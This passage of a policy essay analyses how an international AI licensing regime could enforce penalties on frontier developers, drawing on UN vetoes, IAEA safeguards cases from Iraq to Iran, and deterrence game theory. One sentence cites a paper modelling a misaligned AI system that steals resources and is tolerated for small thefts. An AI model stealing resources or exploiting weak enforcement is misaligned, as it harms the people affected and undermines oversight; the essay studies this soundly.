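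The WTO still required consensus to appoint members of its Appellate Body, which heard appeals from the panels. The United States blocked every appointment as members' terms ran out, and in December 2019 the body was left with too few members to hear a case. A government that lost before a panel could then stop the ruling from going further by appealing to a body that could not sit. Russia and China were likewise able to block the appointment of the Iran experts. In both cases the drafters had removed the veto over the penalty but kept it over the appointment of the people the penalty depended on.

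### Majorities and the General Assembly

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has got round a veto more successfully. In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of a joint UN-OPCW investigation into attacks in Syria. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted by 82 to 24 to let the organisation name those responsible itself. Its new team concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in March 2017. Syria missed a 90-day deadline to declare the weapons and the sites involved. On 21 April 2021 the members suspended some of Syria's rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions; Russia voted against but had no veto.

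The rule required two-thirds of the votes cast, so abstentions did not count. The 87 votes in favor were 85% of the votes cast but only 45% of the 193 members. If the rule had required two-thirds of all members, the vote to suspend Syria would have fallen far short.

The penalty was modest and came four years after the attacks. Syria lost its vote and its rights to stand for the Executive Council and hold office. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) treats the suspension as the outcome of Syria's non-compliance, but losing these rights did not disarm the Syrian government. Suspending a state's rights would hurt a frontier developer only if the developer needed something that came with membership. The draft treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would create that dependence by reserving AI chips above a certain scale for member states.

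The UN General Assembly, where every country has a vote and none has a veto, can do less. Since 2022 it has had to hold a debate within ten working days of any veto. In the debate on the Iran panel, on 1 October 2026, Britain's ambassador insisted that the sanctions remained binding on every UN member (Newsroom America's *UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force Despite Panel of* (2026)). Under a 1950 procedure called Uniting for Peace, the Assembly can also recommend collective measures when a veto has blocked the Council, but members are free to ignore the recommendation. It might make it politically easier for a country that wanted to stop selling chips to a developer to do so.

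### Ten votes to five

Suppose inspectors find that a developer based in the United States has trained a model far above its limit, and 15 governments vote on revoking its license. Ten vote in favour and five, including the United States, vote against.

| Rule | Result | What it takes to stop the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Security Council resolution | The license survives | One permanent member voting against |
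| 15-seat council, simple majority | The developer loses its license | Eight votes against, if all vote |
| 15-seat council, two-thirds of all members | The developer loses its license, with no votes to spare | Six members who do not vote in favour |
| US–China council, consensus | The license survives | Either government |
| Security Council snapback | The developer loses its license, since only five want to keep it | Nine votes for the developer and no permanent member against it |
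| Reverse consensus | The developer loses its license | All 15 members |

If the United States voted against revoking the license, the Security Council resolution would fail even if the other 14 members supported it. If the United States abstained, the resolution would pass by ten votes to four, provided none of the four was a permanent member. A home state with a veto that privately wanted to be rid of the developer could therefore allow the penalty by abstaining.

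The council of two would give the other 13 governments no say, and its vote would be one to one. The United States and China could still agree to punish a French developer, even though France has a veto in the Security Council. The nearest existing model is the commission that oversaw the START nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia, which also decided by consensus. Wasil and colleagues report that the two governments settled their disputes under the first treaty through the commission and diplomacy. Under the latest treaty, New START, Russia stopped attending the commission in October 2021, halted inspections in August 2022, and suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. The commission could resolve disagreements only when both governments wanted to.

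### Does removing the veto only move it?

A sceptic can object that a great power does not need a formal veto, because it can refuse to join a regime that might punish it, or join and later withhold money or disobey. On this view, the Security Council's veto merely keeps the institution from issuing orders it cannot enforce. The deadlock after snapback supports this objection, since the attempt to bypass Russia and China also damaged the committees that dealt with other countries.

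Refusing to join is the most serious of these threats because it comes before the others. Russia and China voted for snapback in 2015, but the sanctions were on Iran, not on them. The WTO is better evidence that great powers will bind themselves, though they had much less to lose there. Withholding money is a subtler threat. MIRI's 15-seat treaty would fund its agency through contributions based on the UN scale, on which the United States and China currently owe about 22% and 20%. Either could leave about a fifth of the budget unpaid and keep its seat.

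A state that vetoes a penalty breaks no rule and leaves the other members with no decision to enforce. If a state instead defies a penalty, the decision stands, and other governments can act on it without that state's consent. How much this helps depends on how far the defiance spreads through the later steps.

In the five-step calculation, the chance of a lasting revocation was about 8% with a probable veto. If a majority rule raised the chance of winning the vote from 10% to 80%, but the home state's resistance cut the chance of execution from 95% to 30%, the overall chance would rise to about 21%. If the resistance also cut the chance of keeping the penalty in force to 30%, the overall chance would fall to about 6%, lower than with the veto. These numbers are illustrative, but the Iran case suggests that the second scenario is realistic. The sanctions returned on time, but within a year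 they had lost their monitors and two of the most powerful governments were treating them as void.

Some of this damage is avoidable. Inspectors could stay in their posts until the members agreed on replacements, and last year's budget could continue until they agreed on a new one. A home state could then no longer quietly weaken the regime by blocking appointments and budgets, and would have to defy it openly. But a government that expected its own developer to be punished first would have good reason to oppose these rules while states were drafting the treaty, when it still had the right to refuse.

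## What happened when states broke nuclear safeguards?

In January 1961 Fred Iklé, an analyst at the American research institute RAND, published "After Detection—What?" in *Foreign Affairs*. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, and much of the argument was about how to catch a country that tested in secret. Iklé argued that detection would deter nobody unless the violator then lost more from the response than it had gained. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, still called Iklé's question the fundamental one about compliance with arms control.

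Iklé had already sorted the possible responses in a RAND study, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Ikle, 1960):

1. World opinion may turn against the violator.
2. The injured country may respond politically.
3. The injured country may take military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement.
4. It may go further than restoration.

Restoring the old balance takes away the violator's gain but adds no further penalty, so a government that cared little for the agreement could cheat and see what happened. Revocation is meant to go further by also taking away the developer's license and its access to chips.

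Nuclear inspection offers the longest record of what governments did after a breach was detected. *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020) covers the eight states whose breaches the IAEA's Director General had reported to its Board of Governors by early 2020. Olli Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, wrote it for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. The Board referred Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Syria to the Security Council for action. It reported Romania and Libya to the Council for information only, and did not report South Korea or Egypt.

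### Iraq and North Korea

IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's declared sites through the 1980s and missed a large weapons programme, which the Gulf War exposed. On 3 April 1991 the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its weapons of mass destruction and gave the IAEA search powers well beyond its normal ones. In May and June inspectors found material Iraq had not declared. The IAEA's Board found Iraq in non-compliance on 18 July and reported it the same day, 15 weeks after the Council had imposed the penalty.

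International inspectors dismantled Iraq's nuclear weapons programme in the years after the 1991 Gulf War and stayed until December 1998. American investigators who searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion concluded that it had not rebuilt the programme. This is the closest any safeguards case has come to a successful revocation, but a coalition had just defeated the Iraqi army, a trade embargo was already in force over the invasion of Kuwait, and no permanent member of the UN Security Council was willing to protect the government.

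North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1985 but had no safeguards agreement until 1992. Inspectors soon found that its account of its plutonium did not match their measurements. The IAEA gave it several chances to explain, then demanded access to further sites. In February 1993 the IAEA's Board called that access "essential and urgent" but deliberately left the word "non-compliance" out of its resolution, because a finding of non-compliance would have obliged it to report the case to the UN Security Council. In March North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the Board found it in non-compliance, by 28 votes to two with four abstentions, and reported the case to the Council. China voted against.

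The Council responded in May with a resolution asking North Korea to reconsider. North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. The next spring it unloaded the fuel from its reactor without letting inspectors take the measurements that would have shown how much plutonium it had made. The Board cut off most technical assistance, and the United States began to seek sanctions, which North Korea said it would treat as an act of war.

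In October 1994, North Korea and the United States signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze its reactors under IAEA monitoring, and the United States promised to arrange for new ones with a capacity of about 2,000 megawatts. The deal offered power stations to a state that had violated its safeguards, but the freeze stopped plutonium production for eight years, which sanctions might not have done.

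In October 2002 the United States confronted North Korea with evidence of secret uranium enrichment. North Korea told the inspectors to leave at the end of the year and withdrew from the NPT in January 2003. In February the Board referred it to the Council again, by 31 votes to none, with two abstentions. The Council still did nothing for more than three and a half years. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006, and five days later the Council imposed its first nuclear sanctions, thirteen and a half years after the original finding. Inspectors returned in 2007 to monitor a shutdown and left for good in April 2009. North Korea had carried out five more tests by 2017.

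The inspectors did their job well in 1992, but the Council responded to the bomb rather than the safeguards breach. An AI regime that behaved the same way would ignore an illegal training run and respond only after somebody had used the resulting model to do serious harm.

### Governments that owned up

Romania and Libya both disclosed past safeguards violations, and neither was penalised. In 1992 Romania's new government reported that its predecessor had secretly done small-scale plutonium work in 1985, and asked the IAEA to inspect. In December 2003, after talks with Britain and the United States, Libya announced that it would give up its weapons programmes and disclosed more than a decade of uranium enrichment work that inspectors had missed. On 10 March 2004 the IAEA's Board found that Libya's past failures were non-compliance, but it praised Libya's cooperation and reported the case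 for information only. Most of the enrichment equipment went to the United States.

South Korea told the IAEA in August 2004 that its scientists had enriched milligrams of uranium with lasers in 2000. The government said they had acted without its authorisation. The Director General called the failure to report the work a matter of "serious concern" but did not use the word "non-compliance", and in November the Board decided against referring the case to the UN Security Council. In Egypt's case, the IAEA itself noticed inconsistencies in the country's reports in 2004. In February 2005 the Director General described Egypt's repeated failures to declare material and facilities as a "matter of concern", and the Board again made no referral. By 2008 the agency had cleared up the open questions in both countries.

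Favouritism could explain why South Korea and Egypt were treated more leniently than Iran, which had concealed the same types of activity. South Korea is an American ally and Egypt a long-standing partner. But both governments also cooperated once the matter was in the open, and the quantities in South Korea were tiny, so these cases cannot show whether friendship or good behaviour explains the leniency. Libya is some evidence for good behaviour, because it was not friendly with the West and had tried to build a bomb, yet it escaped punishment by giving everything up. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case*, most observers count five of the eight cases as serious, but the agency refuses to rank them so that nobody will think small breaches do not matter.

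### Iran from 2002 to 2015

An exile opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear sites in August 2002. The IAEA Director General's reports of June and August 2003 described a "failure to meet its obligations" but avoided the term "non-compliance". Britain, France and Germany were trying to negotiate a halt to enrichment and did not want a referral to the UN Security Council to end the talks. The IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance only on 24 September 2005, by 22 votes to one with 12 abstentions, and postponed the decision to report it to the Security Council.

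The referral passed on 4 February 2006 by 27 votes to three, with five abstentions. Russia and China had abstained on the finding but voted for the referral. Iran reacted within days by ending the extra inspections it had allowed voluntarily. In July the Council called on Iran to comply, and in December, more than four years after the exposure, it unanimously imposed sanctions.

In early 2006 Iran was testing small groups of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. By the time of the 2015 nuclear deal it had installed about 19,000. Sanctions helped bring Iran into negotiations, and under the deal it removed about two-thirds of the machines in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions, and from 2019 Iran broke the deal's limits one after another.

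### Iran from 2018 to December 2026

From 2018 the IAEA also investigated traces of uranium at places Iran had never declared. The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran* records that in June 2024 the Board censured Iran for not cooperating, by 20 votes to two with 12 abstentions. On 31 May 2025 the agency reported that three of the four locations had been part of a structured secret programme that lasted until the early 2000s. On 12 June the Board found Iran in non-compliance, by 19 votes to three with 11 abstentions, seven years after the inquiry began and roughly twenty years after the violations. According to MyJoyOnline, diplomats expected a second resolution would be needed to send the case to the Council.

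Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities the next day (Geo News' *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral* (2026)). The United States bombed the enrichment plants on 22 June, ten days after the finding and before the Board had agreed to send a report to the Security Council. The finding probably did not cause Israel's attack. Israel had prepared it for months, and the 60 days that President Trump had allowed for talks had just run out. But the finding did give the attackers an official statement that Iran had broken its obligations.

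The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants Iran was known to be operating. They also left the IAEA without knowledge of what Iran had. The agency estimated the stock of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade, at 440.9 kilograms, which could make as many as ten bombs after further enrichment (ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026)). Iran has not said what happened to the stock. Security Council sanctions returned in September 2025 because the Europeans triggered the snapback over Iran's breaches of the 2015 deal, not because of the Board's finding.

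War broke out again on 28 February 2026. On 10 June the Board voted 21 to three, with ten abstentions, to demand full information and access (Liechtenstein, 2026, *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation*). The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) dates Iran's non-compliance to this resolution, not the previous year's. When the Board finally referred Iran to the Security Council on 9 September, Iran's ambassador said the strikes had made safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible". President Pezeshkian later said Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement.

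At a Council meeting on 27 October, Director General Rafael Grossi urged Iran to grant access. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) described the referral as largely symbolic because Russia and China could veto any sanctions. In mid-November, Iranian members of parliament debated leaving the NPT (Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026)). On 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and pointed out that Grossi saw no technical obstacle to inspections. Inspectors had visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr in the previous quarter, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026).

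### Syria

Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria in September 2007. In June 2008 the IAEA's Director General told its Board that the agency had received information identifying the building as a nuclear reactor. Inspectors visited that month and found uranium particles, but the Board's members could not agree on what to do. In 2011 the agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. On 9 June the Board voted 17 to six, with 11 abstentions, to find Syria in non-compliance and refer the case to the UN Security Council. Russia and China voted against. The Council discussed the case in July and took no action.

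Syria offered conditional access to Dair Alzour later that year but would not discuss the other sites the agency wanted to see. The inquiry remained stalled until the Assad government fell in December 2024. The new government agreed in 2025 to let inspectors in.

The table puts the cases side by side, with the delay from each step to the next.

| State | Violation | Finding | Referral | Council penalty | Result |
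|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Secret weapons programme, visible after the 1991 war | July 1991 | Same day | April 1991, 15 weeks before the finding | Inspectors dismantled the programme |
| Romania | Plutonium work in 1985, which a new government declared in 1992 | No resolution; the Board's chair noted non-compliance in June 1992 | June 1992, for information | None | Routine inspections went on |
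| North Korea | Undeclared plutonium work, which inspectors detected in 1992 | April 1993, within a year | Same day, and again in February 2003 | October 2006, 13.5 years after the finding | Nuclear weapons |
| Iran, first case | Secret enrichment, public from August 2002 | September 2005, 3 years later | February 2006, 4 months later | December 2006, over 10 months later | Deal in 2015; the United States left it in 2018 |
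| Libya | Enrichment programme, which Libya declared in December 2003 | March 2004, under 3 months later | Same day, for information | None | Libya gave up the programme |
| South Korea | Laser enrichment in 2000, which South Korea declared in August 2004 | None | None | None | Open questions settled |
| Egypt | Undeclared material and facilities, which the IAEA noticed in 2004 | None | None | None | Open questions settled |
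| Syria | Undeclared reactor, which the Director General raised with the Board in June 2008 | June 2011, 3 years later | Same day | None | No progress until the government fell |
| Iran, second case | Undeclared sites, under investigation from 2018 | June 2025, about 7 years later | September 2026, 15 months later | None by December 2026 | Air strikes; uranium unaccounted for |

### Four causes of weak enforcement

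Late detection is the cause that better inspection could fix. Inspectors uncovered the problem themselves in only two of the eight countries, North Korea and Egypt. In the other six cases, they depended on a war, an exile group, an Israeli air raid or the government's own confession. UNIDIR explains that finding hidden sites usually takes intelligence capabilities, which the IAEA does not have. When they breached their safeguards, none of the eight countries had accepted the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. Late detection explains the cases of Iraq and Libya, but not why North Korea faced no sanctions for thirteen years after inspectors caught it.

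Political voting in the Board caused delay, but no resolution in these cases failed. Governments that wanted to wait did not propose one, as with Iran between 2003 and 2005, or chose softer wording. UNIDIR observes that no member openly disputed the inspectors' technical findings in any of the eight cases, even when members disagreed about the response. That agreement largely survived the bitter vote of September 2026. Russia and China joined Iran in a statement that the referral lacked a legal basis and politicised a technical question, which is a complaint about procedure. An AI regime would probably get less agreement on the facts.

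In these cases, the prospect of a veto was enough to prevent a vote. No government put a draft on Syria's reactor to a vote in the Council, because Russia and China had already opposed the referral. China's known opposition also kept sanctions on North Korea from coming to a vote in 1993 and 1994. But Russia and China both voted to sanction Iran in December 2006. Whether a permanent member protects a state depends on how much it values that state at the time, and Iran had become much more valuable to Russia by 2026.

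Governments also hesitate to punish violations because they fear the state will expel inspectors. North Korea gave notice that it would leave the NPT before the Board had even made its finding, and expelled inspectors in 2002 and 2009. Iran cut back inspections after the referral of 2006 and stopped cooperating after the strikes of 2025. Governments have good reason to hesitate. Between 1994 and 2002, inspectors in North Korea could at least see that the reactors were off, and nobody has been able to see as much since 2009. A developer that hosts inspectors in its data centres would have the same leverage over a licensing regime, unless the regime had other ways to see what the chips were doing.

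These causes reinforce one another. The Board may sensibly prefer to keep negotiating rather than accept a certain loss of access for sanctions that a veto makes unlikely. Fixing one cause alone could therefore achieve little. North Korea could also threaten war, with South Korea's capital within range of its artillery.

### Automatic consequences

Pierre Goldschmidt ran the IAEA's safeguards department until 2005 and has argued ever since that the response is where the system fails. Goldschmidt (2010), in *Safeguards Noncompliance*, calls the international community's performance in this respect the regime's "weakest link". The remedy, which Goldschmidt (2006), in *The Urgent Need to Strengthen the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, proposed as the first Iranian case was heading for the Council, is a resolution that the Council would pass in advance. It would bind every state and name none.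 When the IAEA next found a state in non-compliance, three steps would follow automatically. In Goldschmidt's later papers they run roughly as follows:

1. Inspectors get much wider rights of access in that state.
2. If the state still does not cooperate, it must suspend enrichment and reprocessing, the activities that can yield material for a bomb.
3. If it refuses, other countries must end military supplies and cooperation.

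The idea has two advantages. Governments would vote on the rule before they knew whose ally it would affect, which is when a great power is most likely to agree. The first consequence would also be more inspection, so the regime would not immediately have to give up monitoring in order to punish a state. In a 2018 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, Goldschmidt added that the IAEA must refer every case without undue delay, and called its failure to declare Iran non-compliant in November 2003 a damaging precedent.

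The Council has not adopted the resolution in the twenty years since. A permanent member can block it for the same reason that it would block a penalty, and the five would give up influence over every future case if they adopted it. Goldschmidt's own example illustrates a second difficulty. The Board avoided the word "non-compliance" over North Korea in February 1993 and over Iran in 2003, when the word triggered only a report to the Security Council. If it also triggered an embargo, governments would have far more reason to avoid it. Automatic penalties would therefore speed up the third step of a revocation but probably slow down the second.

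One way round this is to tie the consequences to events that need no vote. A developer that refused access for ten days, or missed a deadline for handing over its training logs, would face these consequences without any government having to call it a violator. Extra monitoring could come first, then suspension of the license, and revocation only if the refusal continued. Inspectors would still have to be willing to record the refusal, but that is easier to ask of them than a judgement about the developer's intentions.

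### The states that never started

Nicholas Miller argues in his 2014 article *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* that penalties look like a poor deterrent because the record so far includes only the cases where deterrence failed.

In 1976 and 1977 the US Congress passed the Symington and Glenn amendments, which cut off aid to countries acquiring the technology for making bomb material outside full safeguards. Miller reasons that a leader who expects sanctions will weigh them before starting a weapons programme. Countries that depend heavily on the United States for trade, aid or protection have the most to lose, so they do not start one. Those that go ahead have little to lose, so sanctions fail against them. In Miller's statistical analysis, dependence on the United States made a country less likely to begin a weapons programme only after the late 1970s, when the threat of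 sanctions had become credible.

South Korea and Taiwan both relied on American protection, and when both had nuclear weapons programmes in the early 1970s, Washington pressed them to stop. Countries that later sought the bomb, such as Iran after its revolution, North Korea and Syria, had few ties with the United States that it could cut.

Suppose 20 governments consider building a bomb, the threat of sanctions deters 14 of them, and six go ahead. Sanctions later stop one of the six. A study of only the violators would find a success rate of one in six, about 17%. Counting all 20 governments, sanctions or the threat of them worked in 15 cases, or 75%. But if the 14 never seriously wanted a bomb, one in six is the correct rate, and the list of violators would be the same.

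Selection effects make it hard to tell whether the threat of punishment works. The failures at the IAEA are not evidence that the threat is useless, because the governments it deterred do not appear on the list. Many countries without nuclear weapons had other reasons to abstain, so their large number does not show that the threat works either. The countries most dependent on the United States were often its allies and had less need of a bomb of their own. Miller's comparison over time partly answers this, since American protection failed to keep South Korea and Taiwan from starting weapons programmes. But in the late 1970s exporters of nuclear technology also agreed on common controls, and West Germany, Italy and Japan had recently ratified the NPT, so it is hard to say how much of the decline in new programmes was due to sanctions.

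The record also omits violators that nobody caught. A state that hid its work successfully, or quietly abandoned it, would count as a success for inspections.

I think Miller's account shows that threats work best against states that depend on whoever is making them.

A government can lift a penalty when it needs help from the state it is punishing. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979 over its enrichment programme, then restored it in 1981 because it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. Pakistan later built nuclear weapons.

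### What carries over to licensed AI developers

The nuclear cases most closely match the AI problem when the violator has a powerful ally. That ally may lose the vote on whether a breach occurred and still stop the Security Council from acting on the finding. Someone other than the inspectors, such as a rival's intelligence service or an unhappy engineer, is also likely to reveal the breach, and the accused will control the access inspectors need to confirm it.

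In other respects, the nuclear record makes a licensing regime look easier to enforce than it would be. The five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers, including the United States and China, accept inspections only by voluntary offer, so the IAEA has never had to decide whether one of them broke its safeguards obligations, as it did with Iran. The cases show how hard it was to punish middling and poor states that had great powers as friends. An American or Chinese developer's home state would itself be a great power with a Security Council veto.

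Miller's argument supports the same conclusion. The threat of losing a license would probably work on a developer in a country that buys its chips and cloud services from the enforcing states, and that developer might never break the rules. But the two countries with the strongest developers depend least on others. There are also only a handful of frontier developers, so a single one that could not be deterred might be enough to defeat the regime's purpose.

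Enriching uranium on a large scale takes years, while a training run may take a few months and produces a file that the developer can copy to another site. Bombing Iran's plants set back its ability to enrich more uranium, but destroying a data centre after training had finished would not destroy copies of the model stored elsewhere.

The nuclear record is more encouraging for license revocation where the developer and its government have different interests. A nuclear safeguards finding is always against a state, while an AI license would belong to a company, or to a state on behalf of several companies. The nearest precedent is South Korea in 2004, when the government reported undeclared nuclear experiments, said its scientists had acted without authority, and opened its laboratories. The matter ended without a penalty. If a developer deceived its government, the government could likewise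 sacrifice the company to protect its own standing, provided it cared more about that standing than about the model.

Iklé's category of restoration raises a problem that the nuclear regime mostly avoided. When North Korea tested a bomb, the United States, Russia and China already had thousands of warheads among them and did not need to break the NPT to keep up. If one licensed developer trained a model far beyond the limit, its competitors could restore the balance only by exceeding the limit themselves. Their governments would face pressure to let them do so within months, long before any council had decided whether to revoke the first developer's license.

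## Why might the other members choose not to punish?

Even if inspectors prove a violation and nobody can veto the penalty, the other members still have to carry it out. They announce the penalty in advance to deter cheating, but once a developer has cheated, they must decide whether punishing it is still worth the harm to themselves. Thompson (2009), in *The rational enforcement of international law*, calls this problem the "sanctioners' dilemma". If a developer expects the members to back down, the announcement will not deter it.

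### What punishing costs the enforcers

Revoking the license of a state-backed developer could hurt the enforcing states in four ways:

- Their companies, hospitals and ministries lose the developer's services. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, argues that so many people benefit from AI, among them cancer doctors, farmers and programmers, that no government could hold back its development indefinitely. Koonin is writing about governments that restrain their own industry, but the customers of a foreign developer could lobby just as hard.
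- The home state retaliates, for example with tariffs or by withholding other goods.
- The home state expels the inspectors, as North Korea did.
- The home state leaves the regime. Its developers then face no limits at all, and the remaining members have less reason to accept limits on their own.

As with trade sanctions, each member would prefer that the others do the punishing, and a member that runs its public services on the developer's models has the strongest reason to leave it to them.

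Some members might gain from a ban. A country with its own frontier developer would win customers from the banned company, so its threat to punish would be easy to believe. The home state would then call the accusation a trade manoeuvre, which might be true.

### The deterrence condition

A developer that weighs costs and benefits obeys if its expected loss exceeds its gain from cheating. Splitting the chance of punishment into three parts shows where the members' reluctance enters:

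D × F × C × L > G

D is the chance that somebody detects the violation, and F is the chance that the members then make a noncompliance finding. C is the chance that they then carry out the penalty, which covers the last three of the five steps in a revocation. L and G are again the developer's loss and gain.

With D at 0.8, F at 0.5 and C at 0.25, the product is 0.1, so the loss must be more than ten times the gain. Perfect detection would only reduce that to eight times. If the members were certain to carry out the penalty, the loss would only need to exceed two and a half times the gain.

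These chances can change over time. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, but might miss smaller ones. They expect hidden sites to become much harder to find as dangerous training needs less compute. If D fell from 0.8 to 0.4, the loss would have to be more than 20 times the gain.

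A harsher penalty may deter little more than a mild one, because C depends on L. The more a penalty hurts, the harder the home state will resist it and the less willing the other members will be to carry it out. Suppose they would carry out a fine of 10 nine times in ten, but a revocation that costs the developer 100 only one time in ten. With the same D and F, the fine has an expected cost of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 10 = 3.6, and the revocation, though ten times as severe, has an expected cost of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 100 = 4.

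### A small game, solved backwards

Game theorists work out the value of C by asking what the members would want to do after a violation, and then what a developer that foresees this would do. All the figures here are illustrative. Assume for now that the members are sure to detect a violation and agree that it happened, and that the developer and its government act as one.

The members announce that they will revoke the license of any developer that breaks the limit. The developer then decides whether to break it, which would gain it 30. If it does, the members choose a response:

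| Members' response | Developer's result | Members' result |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 30 | −35 |
| Fine | 30 − 10 = 20 | −20 |
| Revoke, after which the home state leaves | 30 − 100 = −70 | −50 |

If the members do nothing, their payoff is −35 because other developers would start to cheat too. If the developer obeys the rules, both sides get 0.

If the developer violates, the members lose least by fining it, so they fine. The developer knows this and would get 20 from violating and 0 from obeying, so it violates. The threat of revocation doesn't deter it, although revocation would have been more than severe enough. The members would have been better off if they had been able to bind themselves to revoke, since the developer would then have obeyed and neither side would have lost anything.

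Raising the fine to 40 changes the result if imposing it still costs the members only 20. Disobeying would leave the developer with 30 − 40 = −10, so it obeys. But this assumes that detection is certain. With D at 0.8 and F at 0.5, the developer would expect to pay only 16 of the 40, and the fine would have to exceed 75 to deter it.

Reducing the members' loss from revocation also works if the reduction is large enough. If they would lose 15 by revoking the license, they prefer revocation to the fine, so the threat is credible and the developer obeys. Cutting the loss from 50 to 30 would change nothing, because the members would still prefer to fine. One way to reduce the expected loss is to make the home state more likely to stay in the regime. If the members would lose 10 when the state stayed and 50 when it left, they would prefer revocation to the fine only if they put the chance of its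 leaving below 25%.

With these figures, abolishing the fine to leave the members no milder alternative to revocation would backfire, because they would do nothing and lose 35 rather than revoke the license and lose 50. If they would lose 60 by doing nothing, abolishing the fine would make the threat of revocation credible. A mild penalty therefore weakens the threat of a severe one only when the members would lose more by doing nothing than by imposing the severe one.

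*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) solves a similar game in which the offender is a misaligned AI system that steals resources, and people can punish it through their government. They do so only if they would lose less from the sanction than from the theft, so they may tolerate small thefts. A developer could likewise exceed its limit a little at a time, never doing enough harm to justify a response.

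The members have more reason to revoke the license if they expect the developer to keep cheating when it is only fined. They would lose 60 over three fines, more than from a single revocation, so they should revoke if that would prevent at least two later violations. But the government that revokes bears its loss immediately, while the harm from later violations may fall on its successors.

### Do states need the threat at all?

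Some treaty scholars would say the game starts from the wrong assumption. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argues that governments tend to keep their agreements without being forced. They sign what suits them, after long negotiation inside their own bureaucracies, and officials then follow the rules because recalculating every decision would take too much effort. Anyone in government who proposes an outright violation has a lot of persuading to do. Many breaches have other causes, such as unclear wording or a lack of means to comply. Chayes and Chayes call sanctions "costly, difficult to mobilize, and of doubtful efficacy", and would rely on clearer rules, technical help and discussion. They accept that nobody can measure how well states comply in general, so they offer the tendency to comply as a useful starting assumption, not a finding.

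Much of this would apply to AI licenses. Two regulators could count the compute used in the same training run differently, and a country could file its reports late because it has few engineers. Threatening revocation over either would be foolish.

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept that states usually comply well with treaties but dispute the explanation. They use the analogy of a school board member who finds that orchestras with fewer rehearsals make no more mistakes than others, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But those orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. Similarly, states can choose treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway, and such treaties need little enforcement.

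On this view, the key factor is a treaty's depth, or how far it makes states depart from what they would otherwise have done. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with two countries that would each charge tariffs of 100% without an agreement. To sustain a 5% reduction, each must threaten to abandon the deal for two periods after a violation. Even a threat to abandon it forever sustains a reduction of only about 37%, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefit as the cuts deepen. The punishment has to match the violator's gain, not the harm to others, which may be much smaller or larger.

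The historical evidence from Downs and colleagues is suggestive. The SALT II arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union needed little enforcement, but it let their stock of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70%. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s demanded real sacrifices and had no penalties. Japan broke it systematically, often in secret, and the United States converted two warships into aircraft carriers of about 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000. The hardest cases for Downs and colleagues are the arms treaties from the end of the Cold War, which made deep cuts without provisions for enforcement. They reply that the Soviet political system was collapsing, so earlier Soviet plans are a poor guide to what the country would have done without the treaties. That may be true, but it also makes their claim harder to test.

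I find Downs and colleagues more persuasive on the point that matters most for AI licenses. Developers would probably comply very well with a license that required only what the leading companies already do, but the members couldn't tell from this whether a developer would obey a limit that made it give up the lead. A treaty can also fail even when its members comply. Chayes and Chayes mention that members of the whaling convention kept fully to their quotas while the whale population crashed, because the quotas were too high.

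### Punishing friends and punishing rivals

The members' decision to punish may depend more on which state backs the developer than on the violation itself. *The Sanctions Paradox* (Drezner, 1999) contrasts two cases. The UN sanctions that followed Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 cost Iraq about half its pre-war national product, but Iraq gave up no Kuwaiti territory until a coalition drove it out. In 1991 the United States withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees from Israel over new housing in the occupied territories. This was far less than Iraq lost, but by August 1992 a new Israeli government had agreed to freeze new settlements.

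Drezner (1998), in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion*, explains the difference by how much future conflict each side expects. A government that expects more quarrels with its opponent will readily impose sanctions, even at some loss to itself, because the damage weakens a rival. The rival also expects more quarrels and holds out because it fears that one concession will invite further demands. Allies worry less about this and concede more, but a government will threaten an ally only if sanctions would hurt the ally a great deal and itself only a little. Drezner reports that statistical tests strongly support these predictions.

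If Drezner is right, the United States and its partners would readily vote to revoke a Chinese developer's license, and China would probably ignore them. They would hesitate over a French or British developer, although its government would be more likely to give way. America's allies would find it harder to punish an American developer. They depend on the United States for AI services and much else, so their own losses could well exceed those they inflicted, and Drezner's model predicts that they would not try. Most of Drezner's examples also involve large powers pressuring weaker countries, whereas a licensing regime would often need the reverse.

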